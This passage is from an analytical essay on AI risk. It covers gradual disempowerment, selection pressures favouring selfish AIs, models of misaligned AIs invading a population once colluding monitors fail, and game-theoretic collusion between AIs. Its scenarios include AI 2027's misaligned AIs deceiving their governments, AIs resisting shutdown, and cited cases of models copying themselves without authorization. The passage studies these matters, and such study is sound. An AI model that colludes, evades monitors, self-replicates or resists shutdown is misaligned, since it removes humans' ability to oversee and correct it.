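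People may also fail to ask for advice, or ignore it. Before Venezuela imposed price controls in 2003, Hugo Chávez could have consulted almost any economist, and most would have warned him against them. An AI company that wants to keep its customers has some reason to sell them advice they like.

Kulveit questions whose interests an AI adviser would serve. He thinks the most capable AIs will probably come from large companies and governments, and that their training will reflect what those organizations want. An ordinary citizen might ask a government's AI how to resist the government and get a polite refusal. He argues that individuals would have to gain much of the power that states and corporations now hold before everybody could have a powerful AI loyal only to them.

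This answer is convincing for ordinary citizens but less so for the people at the top. Davidson asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if AI were well aligned. They could get truthful advice if they wanted it, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Defenders reply that leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it. But English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled abroad after an invasion. Modern leaders would probably resist too, and a violent struggle between leaders and machines would look much more like an ordinary AI takeover.

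Leaders might also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Davidson's attempt at a plausible version of the scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. People who hand more over to these AIs get ahead of their neighbors and adopt beliefs that justify the handover, such as that AIs deserve to pursue their own goals or that the distant future doesn't matter. They also prefer AIs that play down the danger. These people may gain a larger share of the power humans hold, even as humanity's share of all power shrinks.

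Davidson finds this coherent but unlikely. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. His guess is rough, but the case that most people could lose their influence is considerably stronger than the case that everyone could.

### Whether people would fight back

Even large losses of influence might be reversible. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it collapses. He says that in both, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition, although people throughout history have often organized against changes they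 disliked.

Jedlička expects people to react to AI well before it makes them powerless. They may form movements and countermovements, countries may take different paths, and individuals may resist simply because they feel someone is taking away their freedom. Expectations can matter as much as the technology. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI was about to take over could cause an upheaval before any AI was able to do so. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*.

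Kulveit and colleagues consider opposition but expect the same process to weaken it, so the disagreement is largely about timing. Striking gives workers a lot of power when AI can do 20% of their jobs, but very little when it can do 95%. Davidson thinks a slow process will give people time to understand the problem and respond. Mowshowitz thinks people may pass the point of no return before they suffer much. He quotes a researcher known as davidad, who estimated in early 2025 that an irreversible loss of control was one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty. On that timeline, many people would still be living fairly normally when the last chance to change course passed.

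Slow change also needs a final step that makes it permanent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible path in which capable AI spreads widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. That would happen only if they had no savings and the government didn't support them. A more plausible final step might be for a government to replace its soldiers and police with machines, since protests and strikes would then have little effect. But opponents could see that decision coming.

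Kulveit has also tried to explain why so many capable people dismiss the argument. He describes a "flinch", in which they follow it for a while and then turn to a more familiar danger or a technical detail. He adds that AI companies have little to gain from asking where AI development leads if everything works. He may be right about their motives, but the argument could still be wrong even if people avoid it for bad reasons. He admits that he doesn't really know what is going on. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment matters mainly if nothing faster happens first, though he thinks gradual disempowerment would make coups more likely.

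### What people have measured so far

Most of the evidence about people handing decisions to AI concerns individuals. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and the earlier *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against them. Some users, for instance, asked Claude to write difficult personal messages and apparently sent them word for word.

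Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. The problem grew more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk. This supports the worry that companies could lose customers by protecting people's independence. However, the study measured the potential for harm in single conversations and did not follow people to see whether they lost control of anything.

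Programmers have begun to move from doing the work to supervising it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They watched for trouble instead of approving each step.

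None of this comes close to showing that society is becoming disempowered. A programmer who dislikes an agent's work can delete it and start again, but the thesis is about organizations that can't go back to working without AI, either because their competitors would overtake them or because nobody there still knows how to do the work. Better evidence would be how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation, and whether a tax office or a hospital could still run for a month without its AI.

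## Whether competition favours AIs that leave nothing for humans

A society that no longer needed people could still look after them, if its AIs or their owners wanted to. But feeding and housing people takes land, energy and money. An AI that spent nothing on humans would have more left for new data centers and copies of itself. If such AIs spread faster than AIs that support people, Bostrom's warning about the fastest spreaders would apply to them, and they could win even if they started as a small minority.

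### The conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases this worry on Darwin's theory, which doesn't depend on genes or living bodies. By a definition from the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection takes place wherever three conditions hold:

- *Variation*: individuals differ from each other.
- *Inheritance*: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
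- *Differential spread*: some kinds multiply faster than others.

Web browsers meet all three conditions. They differed in speed and features, each version built on the one before, and users left the slow and insecure Internet Explorer for Chrome. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

AI systems seem to meet the conditions too, some more clearly than others. Differential spread is the easiest to confirm, since people run huge numbers of copies of some models and abandon others. Inheritance also holds, because developers reuse the methods and training data of earlier models and imitate what works for their rivals. Variation is less certain. Hendrycks expects plenty of it because companies will give their AIs different goals and limits. For example, one company might tell its AI not to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking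 it. But a few developers make most of the leading models, and copies of one model differ very little apart from their instructions.

The conditions don't determine which traits will spread, but Hendrycks argues that selfish ones will. He calls behavior selfish if it helps an AI multiply at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. Suppose a hospital uses one AI system that is easy to switch off and another that has become part of the pharmacy, the payroll and the patient records. If the hospital has to cut costs, it will probably keep the second, even if the first is better. An AI that only seems useful may also spread, and one that will break the law when nobody is looking has options that a law-abiding AI lacks.

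Unselfish behavior evolves in nature, but mostly toward relatives or partners who can help in return. Hendrycks doubts that this would help humans once AIs had surpassed them at everything. An AI that designed its own successors might also produce many generations in a day, compared with decades for one human generation, and humans would have little influence over which traits came next.

### Whether developers are more like dog breeders

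The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because breeders choose which dogs reproduce and often kill those that attack people. Developers similarly decide which AIs to copy, change or withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated. They expect selfishness to spread by default only if selection becomes blind, with nobody choosing.

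Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select the AIs that are best at killing. But how the AIs turned out would then depend on what the people selecting them wanted. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild in other ways. Developers borrow features from unrelated models and redesign whole systems at once, whereas most animals inherit small changes from their parents alone.

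Competition might force developers to select for traits they don't want. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers, regulators and courts punish carelessness. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security, and the resulting lawsuits helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has many more uses, and that its developers understand it less well. But people who knew nothing about genes bred useful crops for thousands of years, although some of their potatoes turned out to be poisonous.

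The comparison with airlines works best for harms that customers notice. A plane crash kills passengers, and other passengers hear about it. If an AI made its owner rich while gradually leaving less for everybody else, the owner would have no reason to complain. Customers would select for AIs that served them, but not necessarily for AIs that left something for humanity.

Unlike a dog, a capable AI might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide any trait that would get it withdrawn. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would need to be selfish already to have a reason to hide its selfishness, so its selfishness would not have come from natural selection. For selection to make AIs selfish, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers ever correcting it. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't remove Christiano's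 worry that tests for good behavior might favor influence-seeking AIs.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who study evolution and AI, think breeding AIs could go wrong even without deception. *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans control which AIs reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AIs reproduce in an open environment and nobody sets the selection criteria. Boudry replied that the three researchers overstated how close the ecosystem scenario is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeders of complicated AIs can judge them only by their behavior, which makes rare disasters hard to find. For example, an AI that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If it then did a million tasks a day, it would fail catastrophically on about ten of them.

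AI developers also select for a more dangerous trait than farmers do. A figure from their paper, reproduced in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, contrasts farm animals, which people bred for traits unrelated to human control, with AIs, which developers will probably select for intelligence. Unlike higher milk yield in cows, greater intelligence might help an AI escape human control.

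The two sides agree that AIs reproducing without human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this *going feral*, after domestic animals that return to the wild. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry complains that people neglect this danger. He considers natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, on computers as well as in nature. He is less convinced by the more common argument that almost any goal would give a very intelligent AI reasons to preserve itself and seek power.

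AIs have already taken some early steps toward going feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models broke into computers and made unauthorized copies there. They accept that evolution did not cause this. A feral population would also need copies that differed in ways they passed on to their own copies, and a way to get computing power for years. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody defines measurable thresholds for when a group of AIs can evolve.

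Boudry and Friederich also doubt that very intelligent AIs would submit to blind evolution, because they could plan their own improvement. A single dominant AI could probably avoid it this way. But if ten rival AIs each planned carefully, they would still be competing, and the one whose plan led to the fastest expansion would end up with the most resources.

### When selfish AIs can take over a generous population

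Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, expresses the dispute as a short calculation. The paper is mostly about bargaining between humans and AIs, but one result compares two kinds of AI. Aligned AIs leave a share *x* of their resources to humans and keep 1 − *x*. Misaligned AIs leave nothing, but monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, so it keeps 1 − *σq* on average.

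Each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. A few misaligned AIs can therefore invade an aligned population if 1 − *σq* is greater than 1 − *x*, which is the same as

*σq* < *x*

Misaligned AIs spread when their expected penalty is smaller than the share that aligned AIs give up. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% to humans, and monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half of what those AIs have. A misaligned AI then loses 25% on average, more than the 10% an aligned AI gives up, so misaligned AIs die out. If the monitors caught only one in ten, the average loss would be 5%, and misaligned AIs would take over.

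The monitors might be AIs as well, drawn from the same population as the AIs they watch. Misaligned monitors would not report their own kind. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population, and *q*₀ is the chance of being caught when every monitor is honest, then the actual chance is *q*₀(1 − *z*). The two kinds grow equally fast when *σq*₀(1 − *z*) = *x*, which gives a tipping point at

*z* = 1 − *x* / (*σq*₀)

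With *x* = 0.1, *σ* = 0.5 and *q*₀ = 0.5, this is 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6.

| Misaligned share of AIs | Chance of catching one | Misaligned AIs keep | Aligned AIs keep | What happens to misaligned AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 75% | 90% | They die out |
| 40% | 30% | 85% | 90% | They die out |
| 60% | 20% | 90% | 90% | Their share holds steady |
| 80% | 10% | 95% | 90% | They take over |

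The population recovers by itself as long as fewer than 60% of the AIs are misaligned. Above 60%, there are too few honest monitors, and the misaligned AIs take over under the same rules. A few selfish newcomers would never push the population past that threshold, but a faulty update that reached most copies of a popular model could do so suddenly.

The tipping point also depends on what share of misaligned AIs honest monitors catch. If they caught a quarter instead of half, it would fall from 60% to 20%. If they caught less than a fifth, even a single misaligned AI could start an invasion. Mohseni expects detection to get worse as AIs become more capable and better at hiding. The original monitors, who impose an average loss of 25%, would also be unable to stop an invasion if aligned AIs left 30% to humans instead of 10%. Mohseni recommends taking monitors from outside the population they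 watch, so that they don't become less reliable as misalignment spreads.

Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including a developer withdrawing a model or customers abandoning it. On that definition, Boudry and Friederich are in effect arguing that *σq* is high. If developers withdraw every misaligned AI they find, *σ* is 1, and they only need to catch more than one in ten to protect a population of AIs that leaves 10% to humans. Nobody has measured *σq*, but Hendrycks expects it to be low, because competition will make developers careless and AIs will learn to avoid detection.

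The result also assumes that AIs which keep more resources spread faster. This is mostly untrue today. AIs spread because customers pay for them, and an owner would soon stop using an AI that withheld its earnings. The assumption would be more realistic if AIs controlled their own money and paid for their own copies, or if they worked for owners who wanted only to expand.

A few generous AIs might not be enough to protect humans. In another of Mohseni's results, several AIs care about humans to different degrees, and each values support for humans no matter which AI provides it. Suppose AI A cares a lot and AI B cares a little. While A supports all the humans, B sees no need to contribute, so it invests all its income and grows. A's share of the world's resources shrinks until it can no longer give humans as much as before. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little,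 the human share eventually falls so far that people are no better off than they were before AI, and may be worse off.

### How much caring about humans costs

An invasion could take a very long time. Mohseni ran a simulation along an imagined path from AIs that depend on humans, at 0, to AIs that don't, at 1. With a fixed mix of AIs, people became worse off than they were before AI once the path reached 0.75. Slow selection among the AIs moved that point to 0.68, and fast selection moved it to 0.29. The speed of selection made a large difference, though the numbers depend on his assumptions.

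Christiano thinks competition through investment would be extremely slow to eliminate those who provide for humans. In his 2021 exchange with Critch, he imagined a party that saves 95% of its income in a world where the average is 99%. That party spends five times the average share of its income, and might use some of that money to keep humans safe and comfortable. He said its share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

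The fall would be even smaller if growth were proportional to saving. While the world's wealth grew 10,000-fold, the party's would grow by a factor of 10,000 to the power of 95/99, or about 6,900. It would keep about 69% of its original share, so a party that started with 10% of the world's wealth would end with about 7%. Its original share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28-million-fold. Christiano added that taxes typically transfer much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, and that war can redistribute wealth far more quickly.

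The same reasoning applies to Mohseni's two kinds of AI. Suppose misaligned AIs start with 1% of the resources, aligned AIs leave 10% to humans, and there is no monitoring. If misaligned AIs can gain only by growing faster, total resources must grow by a factor of about two billion billion before the misaligned AIs own half. The supply of planets would run out long before that. Invasion by misaligned AIs is a serious danger only if one kind of AI can replace the other without waiting for growth, as happens when a company changes its software.

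Carl Shulman had made a similar argument about space: spreading to other stars with good values is hardly more difficult than simply spreading. Settlers who want happy lives for their descendants can at first devote almost all their resources to expansion, just as ruthless settlers would, and enjoy the results later. Keeping their values in the meantime may require little more than the effort of remembering them.

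Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. He worried about the early years, when several groups have powerful AI and small advantages could decide who leads. A group that wants more influence will often find it easiest to invest in the most ruthless companies or copy them. Those companies would also have strong reason to seem harmless.

Ruthless companies could spread much faster if rivals copy them. If they start with 1% of an industry and grow 2% a year faster than the rest, they need about 230 years to reach half. But if each one leads one rival to copy it every year, their number doubles annually and they pass half in six years.

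Christiano accepted that ruthless companies would have an advantage once everybody was copying them, but he saw no reason why they would be ahead in the first place. Critch's best answer was that groups with identical values may find it easier to cooperate. A kind company can also copy a ruthless rival's methods without copying its motives, for example by buying the rival's scheduling software and still spending the profits on pensions. Copying spreads indifference to humans only where the indifference itself creates the advantage, for instance when a company moves faster because it has stopped asking its board for approval.

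### Cheap values and expensive ones

It therefore matters which values put their holders at a disadvantage. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes the people or machines that do the work from the values they work for. A parent who is bad at fighting can still protect their children by hiring a security guard. He is sure that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AIs, but human values might still compete if capable AIs served them.

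Christiano calls the optimistic view the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, an agent with good values can do whatever a ruthless agent does to gain power. Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with paper clips and another wants to fill it with happy people. Both build the same factories and ships, and differ only in how they finally use the resources. If racing each other wastes resources, both lose, so both have a reason to agree to slow down.

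The assumption fails against what Carlsmith calls *locusts*, agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even for paper clips, would not do this and might fall behind. It also couldn't negotiate with the locust to stop, because the locust wants nothing besides growth and consumption.

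Carlsmith lists several less exotic ways good values can be a handicap. A good agent may refuse to lie or steal, or reject a profitable method because it causes suffering. It may have to protect fragile humans, and a rival could exploit this by threatening them. It may spend time considering whether it is making a mistake while a more reckless rival acts. It may also be easier to persuade people of some bad values. Caring about humans may therefore be a much greater handicap in some situations than in others.

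| Situation | Likely cost of caring about humans | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful growth, with property rights that hold | Low | Generous AIs can invest almost as much as the others and spend later |
| A rich economy in which people need a fixed amount | Low and falling | The same amount becomes a smaller share |
| Weak law, with rivals who cheat | High | Honest AIs lose deals and property to dishonest ones |
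| War | High | People need food, air and defended cities, and machines don't |
| Rivals that value only expansion | Uncertain, possibly high | It depends on whether waste buys speed, and on whether defense is easier than attack |

In the second case, suppose supporting everyone in comfort costs $100 trillion a year. That is half of a $200 trillion economy but only 1% of a $10,000 trillion one. When *x* is so small, even weak monitoring can prevent an invasion. If monitors took half the resources of each misaligned AI they caught, catching more than one in fifty would be enough.

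Mohseni agrees that growth makes humans cheaper to keep, but points out that an AI that doesn't care about humans still has no reason to keep them. Technology can also reduce the land, food and energy that people need only up to a point, while an AI with unlimited ambitions can always find another use for those resources. The table's second row therefore helps humans only if the AIs care about them at least a little, or if somebody makes the AIs pay.

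Carlsmith expects coordination to prevent many of the wasteful races. For locusts, he sees little alternative to stopping people and AIs from creating them, or stopping them from becoming powerful. This frightens him too, because a government able to enforce such a ban everywhere could also become tyrannical or prevent any further progress. He thinks a world of locusts might not be completely bleak, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious and very diverse. But he still thinks it could be terrible, and that the best futures would require some limits on competition.

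Bostrom's remedy is a tax that he thinks only a singleton could reliably collect, but a less powerful authority may sometimes be enough, because the tax only has to be as large as the advantage it cancels. If caring about humans takes 1% of an AI's resources, a 1% tax on AIs that contribute nothing would be enough, and governments already collect much more than that from companies. If it takes 30%, as it might during a war, AIs would gain far more by evading the tax, and the authority collecting it would need to be much more powerful.

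## Whether AI systems would side with each other against humans

Monitors and taxes can hold back selfish AIs only if the AIs don't join forces to defeat these controls. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, expects them to join forces. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), he writes that if humanity shared a world with 20 superintelligences that had different goals, the natural result would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

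Yudkowsky concludes that people can't stay safe by having AIs watch each other. In his example, people ask an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples to design microscopic machines. A second AI, which secretly wants paper clips, checks the designs. The first can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the second can verify that commitment, it has good reason to accept. The two then act as one agent despite their different goals, so the second AI makes humans no safer.

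The argument requires the AIs to be misaligned with their owners, since a loyal checker would report the offer. It also makes three further assumptions:

1. AIs can verify what other AIs will do.
2. Humans can't take part in the same agreements.
3. AIs gain more by leaving humans out than by including them.

### Agreements between programs

The first assumption draws on a branch of game theory. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two AI companies each got 3 if both slowed down and 1 if both raced. If only one raced, it got 4 and the other got 0. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before it moves.

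One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and defects otherwise. The table shows how different programs do against this one.

| Program you submit | Copy-matcher's move | Your program's move | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical copy-matcher | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 |
| One that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 0 |
| One that always defects | Defects | Defects | 1 |
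| A copy-matcher with one extra comment in its code | Defects | Defects | 1 |

No program does better against the copy-matcher than an identical copy, so if both players submit it, neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*. It makes cooperation stable between players who meet only once and cannot punish each other later.

The last row of the table shows the method's weakness. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a comment with no effect on the program is enough to prevent cooperation. Two copy-matchers written in different programming languages would also defect against each other.

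Critch studied a sturdier program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots cooperate with each other as long as they can search through long enough proofs. This may be surprising, because they seem to be stuck when each needs a proof about the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

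The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem: a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The system can prove from their code that a proof of P would cause both to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, and each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, so Critch proved a version that works for computers with limited time and memory.

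Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. If that probability is 5%, two of these programs simulate each other in a chain about 20 steps long on average. Eventually one cooperates without simulating the other, and the earlier ones copy it. If a program that always defects played against this one, it would meet cooperation only 5% of the time and earn 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 on average, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

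Programs that use these two methods can also cooperate with each other, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). So AIs from rival laboratories might not need the same design to reach an agreement, but they would need to read each other's code.

### Why a neural network is harder to read

FairBot is a few lines of code, while a large language model consists of billions of numbers, with no line that specifies when it will cooperate. Two copies of a model could compare their files and confirm that they match, but the same model can behave differently with different instructions. Each copy would also have to know that the other was really running the file it had shown and would keep running it.

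Behavioral tests are of limited help because an AI could behave well in a thousand tests and still betray others when it mattered. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, cites proofs that finding the best plan for an agent that can't observe its whole environment is extremely hard in general, and suggests that checking an AI's incentives may be at least as hard. But these proofs concern the worst cases, and an AI that wanted others to trust it could make its incentives easier to check by rebuilding itself in a simpler form, though an AI with something to hide from a human inspector would not do this.

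AIs might not need certainty, though. Suppose each AI cooperates unless it detects that the other is about to betray it, and detects a betrayal with probability *d*. With the payoffs above, a traitor gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it doesn't, so it can expect 4 − 3*d*. If *d* is above one third, that is less than the 3 it would get from cooperating. But if a successful betrayal were worth 31, the other AI would have to detect more than 93% of betrayals to make cooperating the better choice. AIs deciding who controls the future would probably be closer to the second case.

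In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of partial knowledge by simulating prisoner's dilemmas in which each program had incomplete information about its opponent. When the programs knew more, more cooperation was stable, and more of it emerged as successful programs spread. The researchers treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion, so they suggest that developers pay attention to how much AIs can learn about each other. But the players were simple programs, and the study didn't test how well one language model can judge another's intentions.

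AIs may also be worse at cooperating than their intelligence suggests. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers mostly train AIs on problems that don't react to them. They imagine three restaurant booking systems that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants even though every system has done its job perfectly. Yudkowsky would probably reply that superintelligences would notice the waste and find a way to stop it. That is a plausible prediction, but it concerns AIs much more capable than any that researchers have been able to study.

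### AIs that want the same thing

AIs that knew they had identical goals wouldn't need elaborate proofs to cooperate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, suggested that groups with unified values might outcompete groups with mixed values because they can coordinate more easily. AI could make this advantage more important, because developers can copy an AI's values exactly, unlike a person's.

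For example, suppose a research AI discovers a manufacturing method that is worth $100 million to one factory, $60 million to a second and $20 million to a third. Sharing it costs nothing. If the AI and the factories all want the same thing, the AI gives the method to all three, and the group gains $180 million. If the AI instead sells the method at a single price to earn as much as it can, it charges $60 million, and the third factory goes without. The group loses $20 million of value, and probably also spends money on lawyers and security against theft.

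Critch relied on this idea when he argued that businesses in rival countries might cooperate better than the countries themselves. Christiano's objection, that companies competing for profit don't share their gains freely, is convincing. Two companies that each want to maximize their own profit have similar goals, but those goals conflict, like those of two people who want the last seat on a train. The advantage Wei Dai described goes to AIs that value each other's success. Copies of a single model might do so if training had left them all with the same private goal. If most of the economy ran on three models, there might be only three such groups.

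Shared values could also help the humans. In a 2022 online debate about Yudkowsky's claim, one critic argued that AIs aligned with humanity would have a common goal, while misaligned AIs would be united only by a common enemy. The critic compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Another participant replied that the Soviet Union had played a large part in defeating Germany without sharing the democratic values of its allies. The comparison also depends on loyal AIs being loyal to humanity in general. An AI that serves the Chinese government and one that serves the American government might have very little in common.

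### Why AIs might leave humans out

Yudkowsky thinks humans can't join agreements between superintelligences because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If they could, he says, they wouldn't need an arrangement of several AIs, because they could build one that they knew would cooperate with them.

People often make agreements with strangers without being able to read their minds, however. A bank lends money to someone it has never met because a court will enforce the loan. People could also ask a loyal AI to inspect the others for them. Promises are hardest to trust when nobody could enforce them later. If an AI offered to support humans forever in return for control of the power grid, they would have to trust it to keep its promise once it had the grid. The AI would have a similar problem with humans. A government's promise might not survive the next election,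 and the AI could not inspect voters' minds to learn how they would vote.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) is somewhat more hopeful. If AIs with different goals merged those goals into one, humans might have enough bargaining power at that moment to get some of their values included. Its author finds this hard to analyze, though, and is nervous about it.

The third assumption, that AIs benefit from excluding humans, partly depends on the other two. Suppose two AIs and humanity are equally strong, and any two of them can defeat the third and divide 100 units of resources. To a misaligned AI, humans are one more party with different goals, so it has no special reason to prefer the other AI. But if the first AI is certain that the other AI will keep a promise of 50 units, and thinks humans are only 50% likely to keep a promise of 60, then the human offer has an expected value of 30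 units and the first AI sides with the other AI.

Fear of being shut down could also lead two AIs to side with each other against humans. If humans were likely to switch both off, each might prefer to get rid of the humans and accept an even chance of controlling the universe, because shutdown would leave it with no chance. They could cooperate without liking each other, as long as each preferred the other's victory, or a gamble on it, to its own shutdown. An AI that expected humans to leave it running would have less reason to take the risk.

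### The deal in "AI 2027"

AI 2027, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how two AIs might make a deal against humans. By early 2028 in the story, an American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 are both misaligned. Only DeepCent-2 sees what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other. Each then tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so gains influence over its country's army and factories.

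In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to help America, China and everyone else flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that designed it. Humans enjoy a year of cures and luxury, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

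The gradual replacement also makes betrayal less attractive as it goes on, so neither AI has to trust the other's good intentions. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power, and the American AI breaks the deal when 30 of its units are already running Consensus-1. It has 70 units left to fight those 30 as well as China's 100. If it waits until 60 units have switched, it has 40 left to fight 160.

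However, both AIs must be able to build a successor that reliably pursues the goals they give it. That means they must have solved the alignment problem, which the humans in the story have not. If humans had solved it too, America and China could use the same method for an honest treaty. Collusion is also easy in the story because only two AIs have to agree, they can communicate in secret, and no third AI is strong enough to expose them.

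In the second ending of AI 2027, the American AI is loyal to a committee of company leaders and officials. The Chinese AI is still misaligned but weaker, and the United States gives it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. Humans can take part in this agreement because they have a capable AI on their side.

AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) combines the two situations. Two misaligned AIs join forces but put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They therefore approach a third AI, Elara-3, and offer to leave Earth alone if it splits the rest of the universe with them. Elara-3 is loyal and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The final deal gives Elara-3 and its human allies a quarter of space, less than their strength would justify, because Elara-3's desire to avoid the deaths a war would cause weakens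 its bargaining position.

Each of the two misaligned AIs in this story would betray the other if it could win alone, and the pact lasts because neither can. Both scenarios end with a version of Consensus-1, but that doesn't make such a deal more likely, because the second scenario borrowed the idea from the first after its author's other endings ran into problems.

### Why a conspiracy could fall apart

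In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that developers can readily prevent collusion between AIs that answer questions, even superintelligent ones. Developers could then use AIs they don't trust to check each other's work. Drexler thinks collusion is easy among a few similar AIs that talk freely and deal with each other repeatedly, but that developers can deliberately create the opposite conditions.

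| What developers can do | How it hinders collusion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use many AIs | More of them have to join | A plot may need only a few |
| Let any one AI expose a plot | One honest AI is enough to stop it | People may not believe the warning |
| Give AIs different training and opposing tasks | They have fewer goals and assumptions in common | Leading models learn from much of the same text |
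| Restrict their messages | They can't negotiate | Agents on the internet can find ways to talk |
| Start each task with no memory of the last | They can't reward or punish each other later | Customers want agents that remember |
| Withhold facts about the wider situation | They can't tell when a plot would work | A very capable AI may guess |

Together, the first two conditions can make a plot unlikely to succeed. Suppose each checker has a 90% chance of joining a plot, and the plot fails if even one refuses. If the checkers decide independently, a plot with 20 of them has a 12% chance of success, and one with 50 has about a 0.5% chance. If the plotters need only a majority, however, adding checkers doesn't help, because a majority will almost certainly join. One reader of Drexler's argument pointed out that dictators often keep their inner circles small, since a larger circle makes it easier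 for a rebel to find enough supporters for a coup.

The plotters also face a prisoner's dilemma. Another reader argued that developers would withdraw any AI they caught lying, so each plotter has a reason to confess before someone else does. Governments use the same incentive against human cartels. In the United States, the first company to report a price-fixing scheme can escape prosecution, while the others pay heavy fines. The theory of program equilibrium matters most here, because AIs that could verify each other's code might be able to sustain a conspiracy that human executives could not.

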